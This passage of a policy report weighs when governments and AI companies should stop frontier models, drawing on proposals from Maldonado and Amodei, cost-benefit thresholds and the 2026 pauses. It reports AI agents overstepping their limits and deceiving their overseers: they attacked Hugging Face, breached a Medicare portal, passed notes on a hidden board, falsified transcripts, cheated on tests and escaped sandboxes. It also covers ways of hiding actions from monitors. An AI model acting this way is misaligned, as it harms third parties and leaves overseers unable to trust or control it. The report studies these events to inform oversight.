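Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants the government to treat a jailbreak as the software industry treats a security flaw. Officials would notify the company confidentially in writing, give it a fixed time to repair the safeguards, and act only if the repair failed. They would then start with limited measures, such as blocking one ability or restricting the model to approved users. The company could appeal. She would allow faster and broader action if there were a credible risk of catastrophe.

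This would have suited the Fable 5 dispute well, because Anthropic produced a repair and Mythos 5 returned first to approved users. It is much less suited to an agent that is already attacking other computers, where the government would have to rely mostly on her exception for catastrophes. Maldonado also wants Congress to write Executive Order 14409 into law. That would make its provisions more durable, but the order contains no power to stop a model, so Congress would have to add one.

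Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put forward a much wider plan on 30 November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that the industry needs to slow down enough to proceed safely. He proposes five principles for federal law, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out:

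- Companies would assess a frontier model's risks before they begin training it, use it internally or release it, and would publish serious incidents.
- The government or approved outside bodies would test models and audit companies. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, an authority could block its release, training or internal use under a defined procedure.
- Embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's, would check each company's safety work.
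- After a large jump in ability, a company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one, and the authority could extend the wait.
- Safety and security standards would rise with a model's abilities, and an authority could block the training or use of a model that didn't meet them.

Amodei's plan would make federal law a minimum and let states set stricter rules in many areas. Companies that followed the rules could still face lawsuits for negligence.

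| | AI Kill Switch Act | Maldonado | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| When officials can act | After a covered incident | After a repair fails, or sooner if catastrophe threatens | When a model poses an unacceptable risk or misses a standard |
| What they can stop | Large commercial systems offered to others | Hosted models already in use | Release, internal use and training |
| Company's protection | Reconsideration and a court appeal | Written notice, time to repair, appeal | A defined procedure |
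| What ends the stop | Not specified | A verified repair | Not specified, but meeting the standard is implied |

Amodei's plan is the only one of the three that would clearly let officials stop a model during training or internal use, where the report's most serious incident began. It also depends most on judgement. A regulator can establish fairly objectively whether a model has caused $100 million in damage, but "unacceptable risk" has no fixed meaning until Congress or an agency defines it. Critics can also fairly object that a large company could afford the testing and waiting periods more easily than a small one. Amodei would reduce that problem by limiting the rules to companies at or near the frontier, but a newcomer that catches up would still face it.

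UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei considers voluntary measures insufficient because only a law can bind every company. His company delayed its next big training run in the same week. It had earlier accepted embedded evaluators, which the White House Accord of September also encouraged. None of these steps gives the government any power to use against a developer that changes its mind.

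Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. AI legislation had largely stalled in Congress by the end of November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that to change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, though they may still face opposition from President Trump. Congress also has to settle a dispute over whether federal rules should override state ones. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the old Congress ends in early January, so Lieu and Moran would have to reintroduce theirs.

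## How much evidence should a stop require, and who holds it?

Stopping a model makes sense when the harm that the stop is likely to prevent exceeds its cost. That depends on the probability of harm (p), the size of the harm (H), the share of it that a stop would avert (a) and the cost of stopping (C). The rule is to stop if

p × H × a > C

so the lowest probability that justifies a stop is C ÷ (H × a).

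Suppose withdrawing a model would cost $2 billion, the model might do $100 billion of damage, and withdrawal would avert half of it. The threshold is 2 ÷ (100 × 0.5), or 4 percent. If rival models offer the same capability, attackers can switch to them, so withdrawal might avert only a tenth of the damage, and the threshold would rise to 20 percent. Unlike Maldonado's test for restricting American models, this rule lets officials stop a model that has rivals, but only on stronger evidence.

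A milder stop needs less evidence. If blocking one feature would avert the same half of the damage for $50 million, a probability of 0.1 percent would be enough. The threshold also depends on whose losses count. A developer that bore the whole cost of the stop but expected to pay for only $10 billion of the damage would wait until the probability reached 40 percent.

### False alarms and missed dangers

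Companies and officials must infer the probability of harm from warning signs such as test results, and the more readily they act on these signs, the more safe models they will stop. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous, with the same $2 billion cost and $100 billion of damage for each dangerous model.

| | Sensitive test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models stopped | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
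| Safe models stopped | 98 of 980 | 10 of 980 |
| Cost of all stops | $232 billion | $40 billion |
| Net benefit if a stop averts half the damage | $668 billion | $460 billion |
| Net benefit if a stop averts a tenth | −$52 billion | $60 billion |

Only about 16 percent of the models that the sensitive test flags are dangerous. Stopping all of them is still worthwhile when a stop averts half the damage, because the threshold is then only 4 percent. When rivals offer the same capability, the threshold is 20 percent, so the strict test is better. The table does not account for false alarms making people less willing to obey the next order.

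This way of deciding works well for bounded harms, where society survives its mistakes and gains and losses even out over many decisions, but much less well for irreversible catastrophes. With $100 trillion of damage, half of it avoidable, the threshold for stopping falls to a 1 in 25,000 chance, and it is hard to imagine a test that could distinguish that risk from 1 in 2,500. There is no agreed monetary value for human extinction, and a large enough figure would justify stopping almost anything.

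Suspending a model while waiting for better evidence also has value, because a company can restart the model but nobody can reverse an extinction. Delay can also do irreversible harm, such as the deaths of patients whom a new medicine would have saved. For the gravest dangers, it makes more sense to set a maximum acceptable risk in advance and require the developer to show that its model's risk is below it. Otherwise outsiders have to prove the danger, usually with evidence that the developer holds.

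### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission more than six weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet and left messages for one another on an improvised board | An OpenAI team saw some of this activity |
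| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert during a hacking test | Responders traced it to the test and the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server | Security staff knew of the break-in, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp the importance of the messages |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests | OpenAI |
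| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected an intruder but did not know who it was |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The public, but still not the source |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data | Neither company had made the connection |
| 19 July | A new alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI, which saw no link to Hugging Face |
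| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies compared evidence | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its agents' role | The public |

Stopping the test on 27 June would probably have cost little. If a delay had cost $1 million and would have prevented half of a possible $100 million in damage, a 2 percent chance of that damage would have been enough to justify stopping. OpenAI accepts that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

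The signals were less obvious at the time. Models often cheat in tests, and agents passing notes could have looked like more cheating. The evidence was also scattered among a research team, on-call staff and incident responders. By early July, OpenAI had enough information to be worried, but the people who could have ordered a longer stop didn't have all of it.

Outsiders had far less access. OpenAI invited three investigators from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, and OpenAI twice invited them back to examine more data. But OpenAI set the period they could investigate and could redact any non-public information. The agreed questions excluded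 the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved or retrieve data from OpenAI's systems themselves.

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, many of them millions of words long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts. The falsifications they found were small and easy to spot, but they might have missed more careful ones. A developer's records are therefore the best evidence available, but they are not wholly reliable.

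Public authorities acted later. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena and other states had asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A subpoena can help establish blame, but it couldn't have stopped an attack that nobody outside the company knew how to trace.

### The Medicare breach

An earlier break-in went unnoticed for much longer. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in an internal test when it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records. The company discovered the breach during a review it began after the Hugging Face attack, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare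 web portal* reports.

According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching billions of test and training runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach and 29 days after recording it. OpenAI attributed the 29-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

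The email went to an address for security tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident's impact as low and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach only on 19 September. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that officials weren't confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September.

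Prime Minister Anthony Albanese fairly complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", but another nine days passed after OpenAI's email before anyone told his office. The government's own systems had missed the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he ordered an investigation into why. Hugging Face at least knew that somebody had attacked it, but Australia could not have demanded a stop in June because it did not know about the intrusion.

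### Why pre-release tests make poor triggers

Testing a model before its release should reveal some dangers before they harm anyone, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers have often seen only a model's final version, shortly before launch. Apollo, which tests models for deception, thinks some of the worst dangers may arise earlier, during internal use.

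A test can also create the danger it is supposed to measure. OpenAI ran its hacking test, ExploitGym, without the filters on its public products because it wanted to see the most its models could do. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the programs in the test cannot be broken into in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues found that agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat, which led the agents to the message board.

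Cheating also makes scores hard to interpret. METR measures a model by how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks it can complete. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating (METR, 2026). If a regulator had used that measurement as a trigger, the decision to stop the model might have depended on METR's rules for scoring cheating. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's account before publication.

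Tests become saturated when models can do nearly everything in them. If the hardest task would take a person two days and a model completes it reliably, the testers know that the model can handle tasks longer than two days, but not how much longer. A trigger set at two-week tasks would be useless until somebody wrote tasks that long, which take more time to write and run.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Apollo lists this problem, known as evaluation awareness, among its reasons for wanting deeper access. Once testers have ruled out cheating, a worrying result should therefore count for more than a reassuring one, because a model can hide an ability more easily than it can fake one.

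Even a clear result needs an agreed threshold. In the dispute over the Fable 5 jailbreak, the government presented its evidence verbally, and the two sides disagreed about how serious it was. Maldonado wants a standard system for rating and disclosing jailbreaks, like the one for software flaws, so that "severe risk" means the same thing to everyone. That would make disagreements easier to settle, but someone would still have to decide which rating justifies a stop.

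### Getting evidence out of the company

By December 2026 incident-reporting duties were in force in the EU and California but not yet in New York, and Australia had no such law. In November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare breach, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The review creates no duty and sets no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), so Bot Mutiny's headline overstates the commitment. The government also kept the review's findings secret.

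A reporting deadline is most useful once a company knows about an incident. The disclosure rules OpenAI introduced in September set a limit of six business days for incidents ready for disclosure and 12 for those needing a minor investigation, according to news coverage quoted in the Australian documents. Counting from 12 August, the 12-day limit would have required OpenAI to tell Australia by 28 August, almost two weeks sooner than it did. It would not have shortened the previous 55 days, when OpenAI held the records but hadn't found the breach in them. A good reporting law would also require developers to search their agents' records regularly.

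Reporting can also expose a company to punishment. Australia considered whether OpenAI had committed a crime, based on a breach that the company itself had reported. Maldonado warns that companies may share less if openness leads to recalls. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by penalising concealment more heavily than a promptly reported accident.

Embedded evaluators don't have to wait for a report. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun work inside the company. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The access such arrangements offer varies considerably, as a comparison with the Hugging Face investigation shows.

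| | Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Three people for six days | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Data that OpenAI supplied, some of it on request | Internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Limits | No direct access to data or to the main model | No customer data, confidential legal advice or, normally, details of model architecture | Cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
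| Redactions | Any non-public information | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |

METR has the strongest position of the three at Anthropic. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company cannot veto METR's conclusions, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive. But METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has three tiers of access, and that evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish.

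METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, and can choose its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. The criticism seems right, since an employee doing the same job could see much more than selected material for one assessment.

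Evaluators with good access might have noticed the May message board or asked why the hacking tests resumed in July. But OpenAI's own staff had also seen the message board, and that wasn't enough, so an evaluator would also need a direct route to somebody with the authority to stop a test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

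A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It makes it clearer which findings should matter. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI shows how one might work. Apollo will check four claims: that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that the model has not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. If a claim fails, the company knows which part of its argument for continuing no longer holds.

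A safety case can trigger a stop only if the developer writes it before training and agrees to stop if a central claim fails. Some evidence can exist only after training starts, so the developer would have to update the case at set points. OpenAI says the outside assessments complement its own safety cases, so at least one developer had begun using them by November, though no federal law required it. A safety case also depends on the quality of its evidence, and the falsified transcripts show why a claim that no subversion has occurred needs more than the agents' own records.

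Whistleblower protection addresses a different failure, in which employees recognise a danger and managers suppress it. California's SB 53 already protects certain safety staff at large developers who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and requires those companies to provide an anonymous internal channel. These protections could help if a company ignored its evaluators or hid an incident. They would probably have made little difference in June 2026, when OpenAI's on-call staff saw the alert, investigated it and themselves concluded that the test could continue.

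## Do AI companies stop on their own?

AI companies sometimes stop their own work. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta paused training or testing, or held back a model, without a government ordering them to. Most of the stops whose length is known lasted weeks, and the companies kept selling their existing products. They decided for themselves when it was safe to resume.

### What a safety framework promises

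A safety framework is a document in which a developer states in advance what it will do if a model becomes dangerous. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes the usual design. The company tests a model for abilities such as copying itself to other machines or helping novices make biological weapons. It uses the results to assign the model a risk level, and each level requires certain safeguards. The company promises not to release the model unless those safeguards are ready.

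Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and other developers followed. California can now fine a large developer that doesn't follow its published framework, but the developer writes the framework and can change it.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, and OpenAI's leaders decide.

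A company can still release a model that crosses a risk threshold if it judges the safeguards good enough. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have Critical hacking ability, and it kept many Astra jobs paused until they met stricter security rules. It confirmed the rating on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, and began releasing the model two days later. It reserved the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers. The decision may have been sound, but OpenAI itself had set the threshold, run the tests and approved the safeguards.

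Under the frameworks, a company's safeguards can also depend on what its competitors do. Under the April 2025 text, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly announce that it is relaxing the requirements, and judge that doing so won't meaningfully add to the overall danger. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels" as its thresholds, and internal governance bodies decide whether a model's safeguards are adequate for release. Under its February 2025 framework, the company's adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

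### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in a policy rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace of development. This is a serious argument, and Rosenbacke and colleagues make much the same one about laboratories in general.

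The new condition may almost never hold. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If a few months doesn't count as a significant lead, the policy would rarely oblige Anthropic to stop. If it does count, Anthropic still has to estimate how far its rivals have got with models they haven't released. The promise to pause also lapses when competition makes pausing unattractive, which is when such a promise is most useful.

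Anthropic had changed a commitment before. In 2023 the company promised to define its fourth AI safety level before it reached the third, with higher levels requiring stronger protections for more dangerous models. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under level-three protections. Obsolete found that the policy then in force described level-four capabilities only in general terms and lacked the promised "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model was nearing those capabilities. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Policies written in 2023 were bound to need revision, but outsiders can't rely on a promise that the company can revise before it has to keep it.

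Six months after the February change, both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some of their training. The AI policy publication Transformer had prematurely titled its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*.

### The stops of 2026

| What stopped | Trigger | Length | What continued | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July: research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face attack | Varied; OpenAI cleared jobs one by one | Work without these tools | Each job had to be safe under new controls |
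| OpenAI, August: reinforcement-learning training of its latest models intended for release | The attack, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Two weeks | Smaller-scale training and testing | Hardened research environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, August: its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | As above | Until 28 August | Smaller-scale training and testing | Tested safeguards and more evidence of aligned behaviour |
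| Anthropic, August: outside hacking evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Followed Claude's break-ins at three organisations | Several weeks for the training environments | Lower-risk training | Not reported |
| Meta: launch of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| OpenAI, September: training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days | Product releases | Break-out tests by AI agents, then repairs |
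| OpenAI, September: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' safety concerns | Open-ended | Other models stayed available | Not reported |
| Anthropic, November: pre-training of its next frontier model | Precaution | At least six weeks | Smaller research projects | Anthropic's satisfaction with its own progress |
| Anthropic, November: general release of some advanced models | The models fell short of its standards | Open-ended | Models already released | Better safeguards against misuse |

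The list covers only stops that the companies or the press made public. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* notes that Google disclosed in September, after a *Wall Street Journal* inquiry, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. The public therefore had no reason to notice any pause Google may have made in response that spring.

Few details are available about Meta's delay. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Mark Zuckerberg mentioned it in September and suggested that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. A Muse model had broken into another company during a hacking test, which Meta blamed on a misconfiguration. The delay may have had other causes too.

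### OpenAI's two pauses

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI first stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining jobs individually, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The two-week training pause gave staff time to attack their own defences and extend their monitoring.

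The company had monitored the work it considered riskiest, such as its main training runs, but not every run in which a model used tools. In August it began requiring monitoring of all reinforcement-learning training and testing that involved tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Small detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems, which check for theft, destruction, unauthorised access and attempts to defeat the safeguards.

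If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This is probably the most useful change of the summer, because staff are now expected to pause an agent when in doubt. In June, they let the hacking test continue after an alert. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting the activity, so an agent could still have about an hour before anyone has to stop it. The pause also isn't automatic, so it depends on tired people following the rule at night.

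OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model, so the pause covered much of the company's internal use of its models as well as their training.

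Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (2026) dates the pause from 25 September, when OpenAI announced it. OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, until the restart on 1 October, which puts its start on the day of the incident. The company didn't announce the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders could reasonably have believed the pause was still in force.

Before resuming training, OpenAI told teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents used previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own set-up to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet, The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network and improved its means of shutting models down. It said it had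 found no easy way for agents to escape without its monitors noticing.

One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites use, and an attacker could have used it to run code on their machines. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying fault in February but didn't release a new version until OpenAI told them about the danger, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

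These discoveries are good evidence that the September pause was useful, but they also make the August restart look too early. The agents probably could have used at least some of the same escape routes a month earlier, when OpenAI had judged its research environments safe enough for its largest run. If only the company checks its restart conditions, it can apply them honestly and still miss a vulnerability that an outsider or a better test would have found.

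Outside checking was still limited in October. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its working safeguards. The Straits Times reports that the groups had not verified the patches.

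The September pause also left OpenAI's product business running. Le Recul points out that four days after announcing the pause, the company released a new model that it rated Critical for hacking. This was consistent with the pause, which covered research, since the company had presumably finished work on the model. But anyone who took the pause to mean that the whole company had stopped would have been badly misled.

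### Stopping before an incident

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results. The company had planned a public release in October, but the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters in September. KTVU adds that OpenAI's researchers had raised the safety concerns. Internal testing worked as it should, because managers acted on a problem that employees had found. OpenAI handled this better than the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which it released despite its testers' doubts.

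Anthropic's delay in November went further, because it concerned a model that did not yet exist. The company moved the start of pre-training from November to January. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic wanted to protect its weights better against theft and make its models behave more reliably. Amodei said that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

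Mathur reports that the company had moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The total does not show how many of those problems were serious.

Anthropic took two smaller measures alongside the delay, postponing the general release of some advanced models and restricting the internal use of one while it finished testing, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes this as a general pause on releasing new advanced models, though the company had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks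 earlier.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making later models more capable. The wait is meant to give researchers time to examine the model first. Safety, alignment and security research are exempt. Amodei calls the wait an experiment, and it is much shorter than the one he wants federal law to require.

The exemption may matter more than the number of days. A model that writes a better tool for finding errors in training could be doing safety work, capability work or both, and Anthropic decides which. Business Standard notes that the field has no common method for judging whether a model can safely help train the next one. Without one, researchers might learn little in the 14 days.

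The condition for ending the delay is looser than OpenAI's in September. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei said he would extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". He did not give a test that the company has to pass. He also made a larger but equally loose promise, writing that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Unlike the February policy, this promise doesn't depend on rivals, but nothing indicates what evidence would change the company's mind.

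### Did the pauses cost the companies anything?

Both companies say their actions had drawbacks. In August OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman, the chief executive, said in September that a greater focus on safety would be costly but worthwhile. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published by the end of November, says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

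Amodei says that delays have set his company back too, and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. His main example is the model Mythos. He wrote in October that Anthropic had held it back from February to June and had probably lost a large part of its several-month lead.

A six-week delay could matter in such a close race. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would use up almost half of its lead, assuming the rival keeps working and the company recovers none of the lost time. Amodei puts Chinese models six to twelve months behind American ones, so the same delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that gap. These are upper limits because Anthropic's smaller research projects continued. Amodei accepts that they will recover some of the lost time, but not all of it, UA.News reports.

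Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that Anthropic lost little by delaying a training run. The company still released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, then Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, ten days before it first sold shares to the public. The delayed run was for a model that customers couldn't yet buy. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay made headlines. But index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, as the post acknowledges.

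The post argues more convincingly that nobody outside Anthropic could see the original November date or will see the day training begins. The best evidence that the delay is real comes from the company's share prospectus, filed on 26 October. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had recently put off pre-training a new model for more than a month, and warned that safety measures could slow it compared with its rivals. A false statement there would carry legal risk, and even Tech Trenches concludes that something was moved. The filing also shows that Anthropic had decided on a delay at least five weeks before it publicly presented the delay as an example of restraint.

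Other critics care more about the length of the delay than its cost. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction but wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible. He would consider a six-week delay negligible even if it cost Anthropic billions. Amodei believes that a company can make the risks very small with good choices and a moderate slowdown, so he sees a few well-used weeks as valuable. The two disagree about how hard the safety problem is, so better accounts of what the delay cost wouldn't settle their disagreement.

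The narrower dispute about cost could be settled with records that the companies already hold:

- Training schedules from before the decision would show what the company had really planned.
- Computing logs would show whether the chips stood idle, ran smaller experiments or served customers. If they served paying customers, the delay may even have raised revenue for a while.
- Release dates and test scores over the following year would show whether rivals gained ground, though many other things also affect a race.
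- Lost contracts would show whether customers minded.

METR's team inside Anthropic may be able to check the first two. OpenAI's embedded evaluators arrived too late to observe either of the company's pauses from the inside.

How much the pauses so far have hurt the companies matters mainly for predicting what they will do next. A pause that does a company little harm can still make people safer, as the holes that OpenAI found in September show. But if the pauses so far did the companies little harm, they are weak evidence of whether a company would shelve its best-selling model for six months while a rival took its customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the near term and sometimes doesn't, which is a fair reading of its record. Since November Anthropic has also had public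 shareholders, who may be less willing than its founders to accept that harm.

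## Can competing companies agree to slow down together?

By early December 2026, no group of leading AI companies had announced a joint pause or a common limit on how fast they develop models. Several of their leaders had said they wanted to slow down, and Anthropic and OpenAI had each paused some work independently. A joint slowdown would keep careful companies from falling behind less careful ones. But each company would have to trust the others to keep to it, and competition law might forbid such an agreement.

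### Two games

Economists study problems like this with simple games, which list what each player gains from every combination of choices. In this game, two companies each decide whether to pause or continue. The numbers showing their gains are invented, and higher is better.

| What the two companies do | Company's gain, first game | Company's gain, second game |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 | 4 |
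| Both continue | 1 | 1 |
| It continues and its rival pauses | 4 | 3 |
| It pauses and its rival continues | 0 | 0 |

In the first game, a company always does better by continuing. If its rival pauses, it gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If its rival continues, it gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Both companies therefore continue and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. A promise to pause doesn't help, because each company gains by breaking it.

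In the second game, the danger is shared, so a company that continues alone puts itself at risk too. If it thinks its rival will pause with probability p, pausing is worth 4p on average. Continuing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Pausing is better when

4p > 1 + 2p

which means when p is above one half.

Firms move from the first game to the second when they come to believe that winning the race could hurt them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. One was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The other was that AI had begun to speed up the building of AI. A chief executive who believes this has less to gain from continuing alone. The same would be true if companies expected an accident to bring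 lawsuits and drive away customers.

A law can change the payoffs in the first game without changing anyone's beliefs. If continuing brings a penalty worth more than 1, a company does better by pausing, whatever its rival does.

Cooperation in the second game gets harder with more players. Suppose a company has four rivals, each with an independent 80 percent chance of pausing. The chance that all four pause is only 41 percent. If one rival continuing is enough to make the pause fail, joining isn't worthwhile, because 41 percent is below the one half needed. Cooperation is easier when a company loses less by pausing alone. If the lone pauser gets 0.5 instead of 0, perhaps because the pause is short, the probability needed falls from one half to one third.

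A company's public support for a slowdown doesn't show whether it would pause if its rivals did. A company benefits when its rivals pause, whether or not it pauses too, so even one that intends to continue has a reason to praise a joint pause. Steps that require a company to give something up and that outsiders can check are better evidence that it would pause.

### How many rivals, and what they know

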